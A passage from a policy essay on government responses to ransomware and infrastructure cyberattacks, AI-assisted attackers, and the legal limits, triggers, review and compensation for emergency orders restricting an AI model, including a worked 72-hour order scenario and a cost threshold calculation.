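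The government had less success with the public. Officials had asked people not to hoard fuel, but drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and most petrol stations in Washington were still empty two days after the pipeline restarted. Publishing a schedule of deliveries for each area might have worked better, in line with the European exercises' finding about practical information. To do that, officials would have needed reliable data from the fuel companies.

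Colonial called the FBI on the first day but did not contact CISA directly. CISA's acting director told senators that the FBI had brought the agency in. In June the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, but this did not help restore the fuel supply. The pipeline security directives also came too late to help, with the first issued about two weeks after the restart.

### Costa Rica: an emergency three weeks into the attack

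The ransomware group Conti broke into Costa Rica's Finance Ministry and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. The outgoing government refused to pay. The ministry took its tax and customs systems offline, so importers had to use paper forms and goods piled up at the ports.

Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. According to Dacar, no country is known to have done this because of a cyberattack before. The declaration let the government buy equipment and services faster and gave the national emergency commission a role in coordinating the response, though both would have been more useful in April. The main tax and customs systems came back in June, and nobody can say how much longer this would have taken without the declaration.

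The emergency did not prevent another serious attack. On 31 May, a group called Hive hit the social security fund, which runs the country's public hospitals. Staff quickly shut down its systems to contain the damage, but doctors lost access to digital records and thousands of patients missed appointments. After the Finance Ministry was hit, the government had six weeks to isolate and back up the hospitals' systems, which was probably its best chance to limit the harm.

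Foreign governments helped Costa Rica with expertise and money. Spain supplied software designed to block ransomware, and specialists from the United States and Israel assisted. In March 2023, almost a year after the attack started, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen Costa Rica's defences, which should help against future attacks.

Dacar says Costa Rica and Estonia differed partly because governments depended much more on computers by 2022. The attacks also differed, since a website usually works again soon after hostile traffic stops, whereas ransomware leaves the victim's files locked. Estonia also had a response team with the right contacts before it was attacked, so its decision not to declare an emergency does not mean Costa Rica was wrong to declare one.

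### What changes when the attackers use AI

Cyberattacks already happened at machine speed in 2017, so AI mainly shortens the time needed to prepare them. Sulmeyer (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that past attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work around official secrecy, and above all to find enough experts. Of these problems, he expects AI to ease the shortage of experts the most. A government that used to have months to find an intruder might then have days.

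Warnings would therefore have to travel much faster than they did in Costa Rica. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for real-time monitoring in the EU. This would help only if someone could act on an alert at any hour, for instance by closing a hospital's remote connections, without waiting for a committee to meet.

Attackers using AI can also change their methods more easily. Estonia's defenders could filter traffic once they recognised its pattern. NotPetya used the same code everywhere, so a fix for one victim helped the others. Defenders would lose this advantage if an AI agent gave each victim different malware. Seizing one company's servers, as the Ukrainian police did, would not stop attackers who had entered through several products.

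The biggest difference from past attacks may be the number of targets. Estonia and Costa Rica got help from countries that were not under attack. The United States could send fuel by road in 2021 because the trucks, phones and card payments still worked. In the opening scenario, drivers might be unable to pay for fuel. The Sociable describes a fictional RAND scenario from 2024, Inverted Rook, in which attackers hit substations, transport, water treatment and Wall Street in one campaign. None of the four past attacks shows how a rich country's government would cope with a campaign like that. Ukraine's experience in 2017 is only a partial guide, because NotPetya mostly affected office computers there.

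It is also uncertain how much more damage AI will let attackers do. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that governments have focused on testing models before release and lack evidence about the effects of actual misuse. If hospitals and developers recorded how AI changed each attack, exercise organisers could replace some of their guesses with timings from real attacks.

Measures that deal with an attack's consequences should work whatever tools the attackers use. Whether a person or a model wrote the malware, relaxing limits on drivers' hours gets fuel to hospitals, and it helps to have backups that attackers cannot reach and staff who can run equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by driving to substations and working the switches themselves. A heavily automated grid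 might have fewer people who can do this. A power company could test whether it has enough crews by having them run several substations by hand for a night, all starting at the same hour.

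## How can emergency powers be kept within limits?

Unlike training a power company's crews to work by hand, giving an official the power to shut down an AI model might threaten people's rights, especially if the evidence is secret and the order has no end date. Good limits would stop that official from acting on a false alarm or against a political enemy but still allow a useful order on the Monday of the opening scenario.

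### The emergency that never ended

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make emergency rule normal before any emergency has happened. Frazier argues that a frightening test result could be enough for state and federal officials to claim powers that Congress meant for an actual disaster.

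The 2015 cyber emergency shows how such powers persist. Presidents have renewed it every year since, eleven times in all, most recently in a notice of 24 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). In *Building Cyber Walls*, West (2021) called it an "endless emergency" when it was less than six years old. West, a military lawyer at US Cyber Command, thought sanctions might be only a small part of what a president could do with it. She pointed out that governments abroad describe internet shutdowns as a defence against cyberattacks and also use them to silence dissent.

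The emergency has also expanded to cover new subjects. Obama declared it after North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, but the 2026 notice lists part of President Biden's 2023 order on AI among the steps taken under it. That part concerned foreigners who rent American computers to train large models. Such rentals are connected to hacking, though few people in 2015 would have expected the emergency to cover them.

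The United States has 51 national emergencies in force, the oldest 47 years old, according to Brennan Center figures cited in Somin (2026), *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power*. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency (Just Security, *Good Governance Paper No. 18*). Congress could once end an emergency by a simple majority vote, but the Supreme Court struck down that procedure in 1983. Concern about emergency powers crosses party lines. Somin, a libertarian, describes the Brennan Center as well to his left but agrees with most of its proposals, and the conservative justice Neil Gorsuch has complained that "everything is an emergency" (Somin (2026), *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*).

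The emergency's eleven renewals do not prove abuse, because foreign hacking is a lasting threat and the government has used the emergency mainly to sanction hackers. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is more worrying. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, without a credible threat to justify it, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington has nevertheless let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

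### What happens without a prepared power

The usual reply is that officials who lack a suitable power will use a law written for another purpose. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country.

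The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards and that the result could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such orders.

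The June order also shows a gap in the critics' remedies. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which it can use at any time, so a time limit on declared emergencies would not have ended the order any sooner. Limits on shutting down a model should apply no matter which law the government uses.

Limits on emergency powers can go too far. Sixteen US states have moved emergency powers from governors to legislatures since the pandemic, and *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) argues that most of these reforms paralyse governors instead of making them accountable. In Kentucky, for example, a governor's disaster orders lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Thirty days would cover the worst of many cyberattacks, but the main disruption from Costa Rica's lasted about two months. Under Kentucky's rule, legislators would have had to meet during the disruption to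 extend the orders.

West, too, wanted clearer powers, because she thought existing law was inadequate for isolating parts of the internet during a massive attack. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the case for building government capacity now, while the risks of AI are still uncertain. Much of that capacity need not threaten anyone's liberty, since a government can, for example, hire people who understand AI models without giving them the power to shut one down.

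### What the Constitution allows

In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills. In a separate opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example involving an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | A suspension under a law that clearly covers hosted models |
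| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain | A suspension during an attack, with no law on the subject |
| Forbidden it, expressly or by implication | Weakest | Using the sanctions law to block "informational materials", which Congress exempted |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because it was inconsistent with laws Congress had already made about seizing private property. He also suspected that the framers feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026) applies this warning to President Trump in *One Emergency After Another*.

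The government would put the June order in the strongest category, but the order belongs there only if using a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export rules to remote access, apparently because its members doubted that existing law went that far. The bill is some evidence against the government's position, though a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018.

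Even with a clear statute, the Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes property, but there is an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could destroy rotten poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because operators could get a prompt hearing. An emergency order covering an AI model could probably work the same way, but the developer would need to know the reasons for the order to challenge it. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply in June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports the company's complaint that the letter gave no specific national security rationale.

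Free speech law favours narrow orders. Courts have treated software code as speech but have allowed limits on what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. On that reasoning, the government could more easily defend an order to stop a model from writing exploits for unknown customers than an order to withdraw the model entirely, which would also stop people using it to write political essays.

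The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. Three days of lost sales would probably not qualify, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that even a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Customers would have an even weaker claim, because in 1923 the Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a steel contract when the government requisitioned the mill's output. Legion LegalTech, which built its product on Fable 5, sued over the June order, claiming a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Unless Congress provides for compensation, a hospital's security firm that loses its tools would probably bear the cost.

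### Courts and the clock

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion filed its suit on 23 June, eleven days after the order. The government withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic's supply chain case took longer. A federal judge ruled in August on a suit filed in March (Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic as a national security*).

Courts can move faster. The Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills about eight weeks after it happened, and in 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers just over two weeks after a judge first stopped them. A judge can also suspend an order temporarily on the day someone sues. But a judge who has heard only a few hours of argument will hesitate to overrule officials who say that hospitals are under attack. A LawAI lecture on AI and presidential power describes courts deferring to presidents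 in emergencies from the Civil War to the years after 9/11.

If an order expires before a court can rule, judges may still hear the case if a similar dispute is likely to arise again. Their ruling could restrain officials who issue later orders, but it would come too late for anyone who lost access to the model during the attack. The law that authorises the order therefore has to include protections for the first three days.

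### What each safeguard costs

Defining what triggers emergency powers stops officials from calling any problem an emergency. Dacar describes the European human rights standard, under which a crisis must threaten the organised life of the whole community and ordinary measures must be plainly inadequate. This standard suits a national state of emergency but is too demanding for a brief restriction on one AI model, because officials could rarely prove both conditions in the first hours.

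The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the trigger is either loss of control or unintended model conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Those thresholds are clear, but officials may not know they have been met until after the damage is done. The bill also may not cover the opening scenario, because the five attackers intend the harm.

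Before restricting an AI model, officials should have evidence that connects it to an attack. A trigger based only on consequences makes sense for disaster relief, because sending a generator to the wrong hospital does little harm, but using one to restrict a model would be dangerous. For example, the outages of November 2026 disrupted several large organisations at once, yet there was no evidence of a coordinated attack.

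A second decision-maker can catch mistakes but slows the response. Under the bill, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). All three work for the same president, and the secretary could ignore the other two. A judge would be more independent. American surveillance law already lets the attorney general start emergency wiretaps first and apply to a special court within seven days. A model order could take effect immediately but lapse unless a judge approved it within 12 hours. The courts would need security-cleared judges on call and technical experts who work for neither the government nor the developer.

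If an emergency order expires automatically, officials must justify it again to renew it. The Brennan Center wants national emergencies to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them, while Somin and Joshua Braver prefer 10 to 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). A bill to set a 30-day limit passed House and Senate committees in December 2024 with only one vote against, but Schmidt laments in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress.

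Attackers can wait for a restriction to expire. Renewing it solves that problem, but renewal can become routine, as it has with the cyber emergency. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has suggested requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension, eventually reaching 80%. For a model order, requiring new evidence for each renewal might be enough.

Reviewing an order afterwards doesn't delay the initial response, although officials who expect blame may hesitate to act. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an audit only of whether the company obeyed. The secretary would also have to explain the decision to Congress. It would be better for someone outside the department to check whether the evidence justified the order. Braver and Somin argue that reform needs both new legislation and courts that don't simply defer to the president (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, Legal Theory Blog,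 2026).

Secrecy is more useful for some orders than for others. If a developer is monitoring the attackers' accounts, publicity could make the attackers leave. If the developer is blocking their requests, they will notice at once, so there is little reason to hide the restriction from everyone else. The government did not publish its June letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. A law could allow a few weeks of secrecy for monitoring but require officials to announce any restriction the same day, without describing how the attackers got past the safeguards.

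Compensation would protect innocent customers and make officials consider what an emergency order costs, but a department with a small budget might then wait too long to issue one. Paying from a central fund would reduce that problem. The fund could repay security firms for switching to another model, without rewarding a developer whose poor safeguards made the order necessary.

### Testing a 72-hour order

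Suppose that by 3 p.m. on Monday, investigators have matched malware from two hospitals to an AI developer's records. The developer has banned the attackers twice, but they keep returning through resellers. The homeland security secretary orders the developer to stop its model from writing exploits for unvetted customers until 3 p.m. on Thursday. The table compares this order with the one from June.

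| Safeguard | The 72-hour order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Passes, because the records connect the model to the attack | Fails, because there was no published standard |
| Second decision-maker | Passes if a judge approves it by 3 a.m. on Tuesday | No independent approval known |
| Automatic expiry | Passes | No end date known; lasted 18 days |
| Prompt review | Fails under the AI Kill Switch Act's deadlines | First known lawsuit came after 11 days |
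| Limited secrecy | Passes if officials announce it on Monday | Fails, because the government did not publish the letter |
| Compensation | Fails unless Congress creates a fund | None known |

The bill's review process is too slow for a three-day order. According to PolicyRisk, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to decide. Even if the company objected immediately, the answer would not be due until two days after the order expired. If it took the full 48 hours, the answer would be due four days after the order expired. Disobeying in the meantime could cost the company up to $20 million a day. For such a short order, the secretary should have to answer within 24 hours.

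The same order would have failed the first test at noon, when nobody had yet linked the model to the hospitals. Officials could still have asked several developers to save their records and look for suspicious accounts, which would have barely affected customers.

An order should also be able to end early. If the attackers switched to an open-weight model on Tuesday, keeping the restriction until Thursday would mainly hurt defenders. The secretary could cite new attempts as evidence for an extension if the attackers were still trying to regain access on Thursday.

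### False alarms and late orders

Officials can make two opposite mistakes: they can restrict a model that attackers are not using, or wait while attackers use it. How sure they should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose an unnecessary 72-hour restriction would cost customers $60 million, while failing to impose a necessary one would allow $540 million in avoidable damage. The expected costs are equal when the probability that the restriction is needed is 10%:

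10% × $540 million = 90% × $60 million = $54 million

Suppose an emergency order would prevent $540 million in damage but cost $60 million if it proved unnecessary. Once officials are more than 10% sure the order is needed, issuing it costs less on average than waiting, even though most orders issued near that level of certainty would prove unnecessary. If withdrawing the whole model would prevent the same damage but cost $540 million when unnecessary, officials should wait until they are at least 50% sure. For banning a few accounts at a cost of $6 million, about 1% would be enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a law should require stronger evidence for broader orders.

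In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later. That argument is reasonable for a short, narrow restriction but much less persuasive for an order that cuts off every customer for 18 days, because most of the harm from a mistake happens before anyone settles the dispute.

Attackers may also want officials to overreact. A group could use a popular model conspicuously, hoping that the government would withdraw it from the hospitals' defenders while the real attack continued with another model. A strict trigger or a second approval makes this trick less likely to work, but gives attackers more time when the threat is real. Compensation involves a similar trade-off if it makes officials more cautious. A short expiry limits the damage from a false alarm but increases the risk that a necessary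 restriction will end too soon.

Preparation can reduce both errors. A judge who is already on call can approve a good order or reject a bad one within an hour. A list of approved defenders who keep full access would lower the cost of an unnecessary restriction. If the list cut that cost from $60 million to $20 million, officials could reasonably act when they were only about 4% sure the restriction was needed.
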